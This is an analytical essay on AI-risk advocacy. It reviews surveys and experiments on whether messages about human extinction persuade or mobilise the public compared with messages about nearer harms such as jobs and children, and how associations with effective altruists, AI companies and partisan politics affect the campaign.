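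In an anonymous poll on their phones, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both polls.

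The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70, partly because the answers came in wide ranges and the middle person moved up by one range. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Agreement with the sentence rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change |
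|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' estimates changed most, although they had started out much the same as everyone else's. Their confidence also rose more. Across the whole audience, people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their minds. The added confidence may equally have come from listening to a fluent speaker for an hour, and it does not show that their estimates became more accurate.

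The experts' decline comes from just two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative. They suggest that experts might give more weight to the counterarguments, such as the idea that a model trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Field gave AI experts safety articles to read and found a slight trend towards concern, too weak to establish any effect. People who know the subject well seem hard to persuade in either direction.

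The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded may explain part of the gap, but people who attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title are also likely to be worried already. Forty people who answered the first poll did not answer the second, and anyone who found the talk unconvincing had less reason to stay for it. Soares was also testing his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems, including the chance that people felt pressure to report a higher number after hearing him.

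### Five hundred people online

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults who had not sought out the subject. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI risk.

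Alexia Georgiadis, who wrote the study, used two measures. First, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. On average, 40 per cent added AI to the list afterwards or ranked it higher, and the figure for individual items ranged from 26 to 64 per cent. Second, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

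The first measure can overstate how persuasive the media items were, because someone who has just read about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what could wipe out humanity, whether or not the article convinced her. The second measure is stricter, but participants answered questions in the same form twice within minutes, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. They were also paid to read to the end, whereas most people who come across an article online don't finish it.

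Comparisons between the items are even less reliable. With 50 people in a group, a result of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the spread between items could be due to chance. One CNN video did unusually well, which a reader of the study attributed to Stephen Hawking's appearance in it. Another reader pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had not done unusually well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the author James Barrat.

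A follow-up in April 2023, described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in TIME raised the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. Another TIME article, which the Observatory's director had co-written, raised it by only about 4. An Economist article led 52 per cent of the people who saw it to add AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or move it up the list. That was the highest share for any item, compared with about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News.

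The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80 per cent of participants had at least some trust in the Economist, but fewer than 60 per cent on average trusted Fox. Another commenter had warned, however, that 74 per cent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, so their low trust in Fox is unsurprising. A conservative audience might have responded best to Fox. The Observatory's conclusion fits the advocates' reasons for using creators, as long as the creators speak to people who already trust them. In the first study participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, but the question was about YouTube channels in general and did not measure trust in a channel that people had followed for years.

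### Would the effect last?

Neither the Harvard survey nor the Observatory's studies followed up with participants. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, the 6.8-point increase would shrink to between 3 and 4 points, without adjusting for any participants who answered to please the questioner.

A proper test would randomly assign people to watch a video about AI risk or one about something else, then question both groups some weeks later in a survey with no obvious connection to the video. The comparison group would show how much answers change because of the passage of time or the survey itself. No published trial of AI-risk media seems to have done all of this. An Oxford master's dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, comes closest. It tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans.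 Fear and a credible message raised people's sense of the risk, but convincing them that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it.

An advocacy group with $8 million to spend on advertisements could run a better test by showing them in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then polling people in both sets of towns a month after the last advertisement ran.

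## Should campaigners lead with extinction or with nearer harms?

Yudkowsky and Soares put extinction in the title of their book, while the Future of Life Institute left it out of its advertisements. Advocates disagree about which approach is better, and many critics outside the movement would rather they stopped talking about extinction.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and cites critics in the Washington Post who thought that believers in AI catastrophe were obsessed with one kind of disaster "to the exclusion of many others". The critics had in mind harms that have already happened to identifiable people. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system wrongly identified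 him, according to Waging Nonviolence. Other people have lost work to AI or been targeted with deepfake pornography.

A House of Lords committee similarly called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this and objects on behalf of poorer countries, where misinformation had done damage before chatbots arrived. It argues that rich countries' fear of extinction attracts investment to the digital economy while other people bear the burdens.

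All these critics assume that attention is limited, but a newspaper reader's attention and a minister's are limited in different ways. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested readers' attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about either existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

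Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had just read about extinction should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups in scale points.

| Rating | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
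|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not appear in June, when Hoes and Gilardi asked again with a larger sample. In February, reading about extinction even made people think AI slightly more capable of immediate harm. Participants generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of both about the same, which may mean that many did not take extinction literally.

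Hoes had no obvious wish to help the campaigners. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. In the University of Zurich's press release, she made a more careful claim than the one in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

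Her caution was justified, because a parliamentary committee has to choose which inquiries to hold, while a participant in an experiment can rate every danger highly. The control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not the whole campaign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

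The critics' argument is probably weaker for news coverage. Existential risk appeared in only about 7 per cent of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected, which leaves plenty of room for other harms. The effect on legislatures is harder to judge. If a congressional aide has 20 or 30 minutes a year for AI, as the Center for AI Policy's director estimated, one briefing on extinction could use up all of that time.

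*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument, including the claim that politicians had shifted their focus to the future, and judged the argument "largely unsupported". It found that attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had in some cases grown. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Attention to AI of every kind was growing, and attention to bias or surveillance might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, although critics have not shown that it would have.

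The two sets of worries may also be more closely connected than the quarrel suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, AI propaganda that damages relations between two nuclear powers does harm now and also makes a war harder to avert. The paper does not estimate how likely such mechanisms are, so it gives campaigners a reason to care about both subjects but no basis for choosing which to raise first.

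### The case for starting with nearer harms

Many advocates who accept the risk of extinction still think it is a poor message to lead with. In June 2025 Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its report on the survey, found that 60 per cent worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57 per cent about mass unemployment. About two thirds of parents said they would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52 per cent would worry about a friendship. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

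AI itself ranked low on the list of important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but it has risen since. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues among Americans but had gained more importance over the past year than any other. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a later survey of 15 countries, in which just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

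How people rank their worries about AI depends on the country and on the options the pollster offers. When Futurion (2026) put similar questions to Swedes, they were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. Seismic's figures also don't show that people are indifferent to the larger danger. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, note that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about relationships or jobs. The case for leading with nearer harms therefore has to rest on which worries make people act rather than on how many people have them.

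Trippenbach and colleagues tested this with 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or writing to a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, which they could do in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

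| Theme | How its messages did | Groups that responded well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Best on average | People of 65 and over |
| Children | Nearly as well, with little difference between messages | People of 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modestly | Trump voters, the oldest |
| Mental health | Poorly, mostly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Poorly | People aged 25 to 34 |
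| Existential risk | Worst on average | None, though it came fourth among those aged 18 to 24 |

The mental health theme scored poorly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was neutral. With only three messages in a theme, one weak message can change the average considerably. Extinction may have had weak messages too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it. Their detailed results put existential risk last or second-last in most groups, although their abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

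Messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction, even though an attack with an AI-designed weapon could cause human extinction. Part of the campaigners' case may therefore work when they describe a specific danger without mentioning extinction.

The method compares messages with each other and doesn't show how many people any of them would move to act. A respondent who would never write to a politician still had to choose a winner 15 times. Focus groups raised a related doubt about the most successful theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

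Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. They concede that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI. A simpler explanation is that many respondents don't believe the extinction claim. If so, campaigners who lead with nearer harms instead will get more signatures but won't make people more likely to believe it.

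Social Change Lab, which studies protest, asked donors for $52,750 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, partly to pay for experiments with eight conditions. In March 2026 it reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for regulation, so at least some of the willingness was genuine.

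Extinction came last in both countries, so its poor result is probably not an accident of wording. But the results differ on what campaigners should lead with instead. Messages about jobs did best in America, where environmental harm was not among the choices, but only moderately well in Britain.

A popular theme does little for people worried about extinction unless it leads to laws that reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could. After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, legislators became interested in safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against larger dangers. They acknowledge that campaigns might instead win only age limits and parental controls, which calm the public without putting any of those safeguards in place.

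Both outcomes have precedents. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The law now reaches well beyond the harm that prompted it, although it still governs what reaches users and not what companies train. The bans on facial recognition in some American cities are a less hopeful example. Waging Nonviolence describes such victories as "disparate and localized" and says they never combined into a larger movement.

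Some groups want to start with nearer harms because those harms matter in themselves. The AI Now Institute studies the power of technology companies. In its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, one speaker says people should see AI as something affecting their material lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there". Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who expressed the same feeling: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

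### The case for saying extinction first

One PauseAI organiser used to agree with the gradual approach. He expected people who joined for any reason to eventually come to fear extinction, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year of soul-searching, he decided he had been wrong.

His reason was mostly practical. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, which had 80,000 members, to share its material, and he recalls that nobody took it up. Press campaigns about copyright also got little attention. He admits he doesn't know why. He now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does, even when the immediate issue is something else. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, the protesters gave extinction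 as a reason to care on their placards, in their speeches and in a comic sketch.

This is one person's account, and the artists may have ignored PauseAI because it offered them a pause in training when they wanted payment for their work. Still, he was trying to recruit people, which neither message test measured and which is harder than getting them to prefer one sentence to another. His experience doesn't contradict PauseAI's claim that marchers with other worries came to support a pause after talking to its members, because those marchers had already turned up.

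In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Mikhail Samin objects that the indirect approach could succeed and still do harm. If campaigners persuade legislators that AI is dangerous because users can trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards, or because terrorists could use them to make a biological weapon, the legislators might pass a law against both. AI companies could then spend billions on solving exactly those problems, comply with the law and go on building more powerful systems. Samin fears the result would be AI that is "safe and ethical until they're smart enough to kill you".

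The campaigners would then have to ask for a different law. They would be telling legislators who had accepted a delay in the economic benefits of AI until the safeguards worked that they must keep waiting, for a reason nobody had mentioned before. By then, officials and companies would have organised themselves around the existing rules, and a newspaper might report that the campaigners had concealed their motives all along. Samin thinks hiding the real argument would be dishonest as well as unwise, because voters and politicians are adults who can follow it.

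Samin also worries about campaigners who talk about subjects they don't know. One group had published a page predicting that criminals would use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. He thought a security expert would laugh at it, since defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses. He also thought the page might encourage governments to invest in AI for hacking. The group changed some of the text after he complained.

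Several readers disagreed. One thought an imperfect law would at least establish AI as an industry that needs oversight. In that reader's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will advance slowly enough for modest laws to help, and a 50 per cent chance that they will work if it does. Modest laws do nothing if AI advances fast. They therefore have a 40 per cent chance of working overall (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 5 per cent for a strategy that might work at either speed but probably won't.

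The figures were only illustrative, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Modest laws remain the better option unless the chance of slow progress falls below 10 per cent. But the calculation assumes that passing a modest law doesn't change the chance of passing a stronger one, which Samin disputes. He also replied that a few months' delay would be worthless because nobody was close to knowing how to control such a system.

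Another reader thought the worry about dishonesty was unrealistic, since people in politics constantly say things they don't quite believe. That may be true of ordinary lobbyists, but it is a riskier defence for a movement that relies mainly on the credibility of its scientists. No study seems to have measured how much trust campaigners lose when their full motives come out, so both sides are guessing.

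Samin later softened his position after talking to people in Washington. He wrote that it might be fine to use other risks "to get you into the room", as long as campaigners then talked about existential risk as well. The people he talked to also confirmed several of his fears about advocacy going wrong. He has since added that the post no longer fully represents his views.

His revised position is close to the advice in the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, which suggests listening to what already worries people and building on it. Someone who fears unemployment may really fear losing control of her life, which is similar to fearing that humanity will lose control of its future. People who have heard about biased software already know that machines don't always learn what their makers intended. The charity advises against the phrase "existential risk" only because it is jargon,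 and recommends "human extinction" instead.

A campaigner who follows this advice begins with jobs and gets to extinction in the same conversation. This mostly answers Samin's objection to leaving extinction out, but it takes time. A one-minute advertisement or a one-line test message has room for one idea. ControlAI's staff had whole meetings to explain their case, and over a hundred British politicians signed a statement that contained the word "extinction". Testing one-line messages on the public is a poor guide to what a legislator will accept after half an hour of explanation.

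### What would a ban on new data centres do?

A two-year national ban on building large data centres would be one of the easier AI laws to find support for in the United States. More than 800 local groups in 49 states are fighting such projects, and *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes protests and votes against data centres as the main outlet for populist anger about AI.

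People who live near a proposed data centre would get nearly everything they want, because nobody would build next to them, take their water or push up their electricity bills, but people who live near an existing one would get nothing.

Climate campaigners would get part of what they want. A very large data centre uses about as much electricity as a town of 30,000 to 40,000 people, according to Campaign against Climate Change's *AI and datacentres*, and some developers build fossil-fuel power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. But the same group believes AI does its greatest damage to the climate by helping companies extract oil and gas, and those companies could keep using AI for this on the computers already running.

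A ban on new data centres would do little for workers. Employers could still replace staff with existing AI models, although a shortage of computing power might raise prices and slow them down, and builders would lose contracts. The ban would do even less to protect children. Global Action Plan's *Big tech* combines campaigns against data centres and for child safety online, but a chatbot that already talks to lonely teenagers can keep running without new data centres. So can a police force's facial recognition system or an employer's biased hiring software.

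The ban's one real attraction for people worried about extinction is that a shortage of computing power should slow AI companies, which have relied on ever more of it to train their strongest models. Companies could get around the shortage by building abroad, training more efficiently, or moving existing machines from serving customers to training. The ban would not require them to test a model or disclose what they were training.

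Samin's fear about laws passed for other reasons applies here too. A developer could offer to recycle its cooling water, build its own solar farm and pay for the local grid. That would answer most of the neighbours' complaints, and the legislature could lift the ban even though the models were no safer. Some supporters might settle for much less than a ban anyway. The Ecologist's *Public say, not okay computer* reports a British poll in which 88 per cent wanted data centre operators to disclose their environmental impact, and 82 per cent wanted the government to set criteria for who gets energy. A law could do both without stopping any data centre from being built.

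Campaigners could try to prevent this by adding a condition that the ban ends only when developers show they know how to control their most powerful systems. But the neighbours have no reason of their own to keep the ban until then, and legislators would ask what the condition has to do with water.

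## Which disliked groups is AI risk associated with, and what does that cost?

Campaigners have less control over which disliked groups people associate them with than over their own words. Critics who dismiss AI risk usually connect it with effective altruists and rationalists, the AI companies, or the political left, and each connection is partly real.

### Why people judge the messenger

One familiar source cue for voters is which party supports a proposal. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested the power of this cue in four studies. In each, between 28 and 79 liberal or conservative students read a news article about a welfare plan. Cohen varied how generous the plan was and which party supported it. Liberals preferred a generous plan and conservatives a strict one when no party was named, but when one was, both groups followed their own party almost regardless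 of what the plan contained.

Their party's support changed the students' factual assumptions about the plan and their moral view of it. They did not think the party had influenced them, although they thought it influenced other people.

Cohen used small samples of students, and other evidence suggests that people can resist party cues. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, in which people who received clear information about a policy relied less on their party's position. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Campaigners can probably explain a proposed law clearly enough for this to help, but the danger the law is meant to address is harder to explain.

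Looking closely at the evidence does not always help either. In identity-protective reasoning, people examine a claim more critically if accepting it would set them apart from their group. In 2013 Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. Some were told the numbers were about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others that the same numbers were about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Participants who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream, but on guns they did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among the most numerate, an answer that suited their politics raised the chance of reading the table correctly by 45 percentage points, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. Some later replications have not found this larger effect among the most numerate. If it is real, educating people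 about AI would not prevent a partisan split, because well-informed partisans would be better at finding faults in whatever the other side believed.

People can also dislike activists as a type, even if they share the cause. Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists* summarises a five-part study of this, published in 2013 by Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto. When 228 Americans described typical activists, they often called environmentalists "tree-huggers" and feminists "man-hating". In the last part, 140 people read an article about climate change. Some were told that its author held rallies outside chemical laboratories, some that he raised money through social events, and some were told nothing about his activism. Those told about the rallies, which marked him as a "typical" environmentalist, were less motivated to adopt greener habits than either of the other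 groups, according to a passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*.

Activists may not realise this. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of Feinberg and colleagues' research on protest, found that political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win public support. Nobody seems to have repeated Bashir's experiment with AI protesters, but they may suffer from a similar stereotype, especially since the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home.

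It can be sensible to judge a claim by its source when campaigners ask the public to trust the people who endorse it, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. It is then fair to ask who pays those people, what they stand to gain and whether they reached their opinions independently. Their clothes, jargon and odd hobbies don't bear on those questions. The argument that a capable machine would resist shutdown is different, because readers can examine it step by step and its quality doesn't depend on who makes it.

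### Effective altruists and rationalists

Much of the money for AI safety has come from Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 and distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and many smaller groups. If three of its grantees publish similar warnings, a journalist may mistake them for independent sources. The grantees may have held their views long before they received any money, but a reader still needs to know about the shared funder to judge how much weight to give their agreement.

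In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Critics worried that a billionaire's foundation was steering legislators' attention towards extinction risk and away from the harms AI was already causing. Horizon denied pushing the fellows towards any agenda. The arrangement was not unusual, since scientific societies and other outside bodies have long paid for fellows in Congress. But a fellow helping to write AI rules can influence a law without voters knowing who pays her. The same complaint would be fair if an oil company paid for fellows who worked on energy, so it does not depend on disliking effective altruists.

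The movement's most damaging association was with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was one of the best-known effective altruists, and other prominent effective altruists had held him up as an example of earning money to give it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His charitable fund had supported AI safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety. The fraud has no bearing on whether an AI system would resist shutdown, but critics could reasonably ask why people who claimed to be good at foreseeing disasters had missed one at their largest new donor.

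Academic critics have also attacked the movement's ideas. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four cover hopes of improving people and minds through technology or better reasoning, cosmism looks to a future in space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to eugenics and argue that they inspired both the race to build human-level AI and the fear of it.

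Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, set out the TESCREAL charge and the replies to it. Some researchers, including some outside AI safety, object that the acronym merges separate ideas. They add that trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can be worthwhile whatever its advocates believe about other subjects. The second reply seems right. The history behind the charge is partly accurate, since Yudkowsky's institute began by trying to build a superintelligence and Bostrom was a prominent transhumanist. But Hinton and Bengio came from university research on neural networks, and anyone who rejects the argument for AI risk because of its early supporters still has to explain why these two agree with it.

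The critics have a stronger case when they object to the field's narrow membership. They say its members are mostly highly educated, secular white men from comfortable backgrounds who claim to speak for humanity. One critic quoted by Bristow and colleagues thinks such people worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". That is a guess about motives, and the danger would be no smaller if it were right. But people with similar lives could easily overlook harms that none of them has experienced, and several people in the field whom McLean interviewed had also called it insular.

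Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI safety dismissed work on bias as "pet issues", while some of their critics called the fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion. They think each side stereotypes the other. Both sides want stronger regulation, doubt that AI companies will take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same proposals. Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel makes it harder for the two sides to trust each other and work together. Campaigners could therefore lose the support of experienced allies for an audit or liability law.

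The damage among the general public was probably small, because most people had never heard of effective altruism. In April 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, surveyed 6,130 American adults and estimated that 6.7 per cent had heard of effective altruism on a generous reading of their answers, and 2.6 per cent on a stricter one. FTX's collapse, which came after the survey, must have made the name better known, but it did not stop scientists, executives and governments from taking up the extinction statement about six months later. The association probably does more harm in Washington, where staffers read Politico, than among voters who don't recognise the name.

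### The AI companies

Kayser-Bril, who works at the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, thinks that talk of extinction is good business. He contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, the tobacco companies asked for more research, and other industries copied them. In his account, AI executives instead advertise the danger of their own products. He says the nuclear power industry never did this and always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

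He thinks talk of catastrophe helps the companies by distracting legislators from existing harms and by letting the makers of AI present themselves as the only people able to control it. As an earlier example of such distraction, he claims that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a futuristic transport system, in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California. He suggests, half seriously, that the executives might have agreed on their plan at a secret meeting in 2023, but he thinks it more likely that they saw how well talk of catastrophe worked and went along with it.

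Yudkowsky and Bostrom were arguing that AI poses an existential risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that companies invented the argument. If the aim was to weaken the EU's AI Act, it was not very successful, since the final law placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. But companies can exploit a warning they did not invent. Altman asked Congress for a licensing system in May 2023, and the next month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. The two reports together gave readers reason to ask what kind of regulation he wanted.

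President Trump made almost the opposite accusation in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development and Altman and Musk had supported him. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Whether regulation hurts the leading companies depends on the rule. A licence that costs $10 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could keep out a start-up. A halt to training large models would hurt OpenAI far more than a start-up that could not afford to train one. Kayser-Bril's criticism applies best to voluntary codes and to rules that large companies can easily meet.

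Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay warning about AI, because a slower build-out could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown, and OpenAI's president helped fund a super PAC that opposes strict regulation. If fear of extinction were simply marketing, the industry would have less reason to fight over it. Individual companies could still profit from the fear, for example by persuading customers that a model dangerous enough to worry its makers must also be very good.

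David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and with competition from freely available models, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Sacks shares some of Kayser-Bril's suspicion, but he thinks the alarm is a campaign for regulation, while Kayser-Bril suspects that companies use the story to avoid it. We would have to look at particular proposals to tell which of them is closer to the truth.

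Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, distrusted AI executives but took seriously their claim that the technology was dangerous. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," she said in a statement reported in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. She wanted strict rules for both existing and future harms. For campaigners, this is the most useful kind of distrust, because it leads to stronger regulation than the executives ask for.

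### The political left

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax in a series of social media posts. He compared it with the investigation into his links with Russia, his two impeachments and what he called the "Global Warming Scam", quoted in Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. He blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and clever president. He also accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel".

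The next day, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that Trump had meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years. Many people who worry about extinction could agree with that, since a danger does not have to be certain or imminent to be worth preventing. But Trump had also rejected the case for government safeguards.

According to Basu, Sacks included former Biden officials in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Anthropic has hired some of them. Prominent politicians on the left have also taken up the cause. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban developing superintelligence, and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. An American who heard about AI mainly from politicians that month could reasonably have concluded that AI risk was a left-wing issue.

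But Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum on AI in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A Conservative prime minister hosted the first international AI safety summit, and Musk, one of the most outspoken people on the subject, spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank popular with conservatives, surveyed American voters three times in 2025 and found that voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed overriding state AI laws (Institute for Family Studies, 2026).

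Press coverage before Trump's posts also made AI danger look like a concern of both the right and the left. Allaham and colleagues studied American outlets between 2022 and 2024 and found that right-leaning outlets most often covered misuse by criminals and other malicious people, while left-leaning outlets most often covered damage to society, the economy and the environment. Conservative readers could therefore already worry about AI without adopting a left-wing view of the economy.

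Conservatives can also oppose the campaigners' remedies for practical reasons, without prejudice against anyone. In summer 2026, some conservative men told the research company Engagious that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of them were willing to support a binding international agreement. Campaigners could answer their objection with a better proposal.

### When did the parties change places?

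Republicans used to worry more than Democrats about AI. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports answers to a question Pew has asked since 2021, with independents counted under the party they lean towards. The table shows the share of each party who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
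|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The partisan gap in concern moved by 20 points between 2023 and 2026, half because Democrats became more worried and half because Republicans became less worried. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

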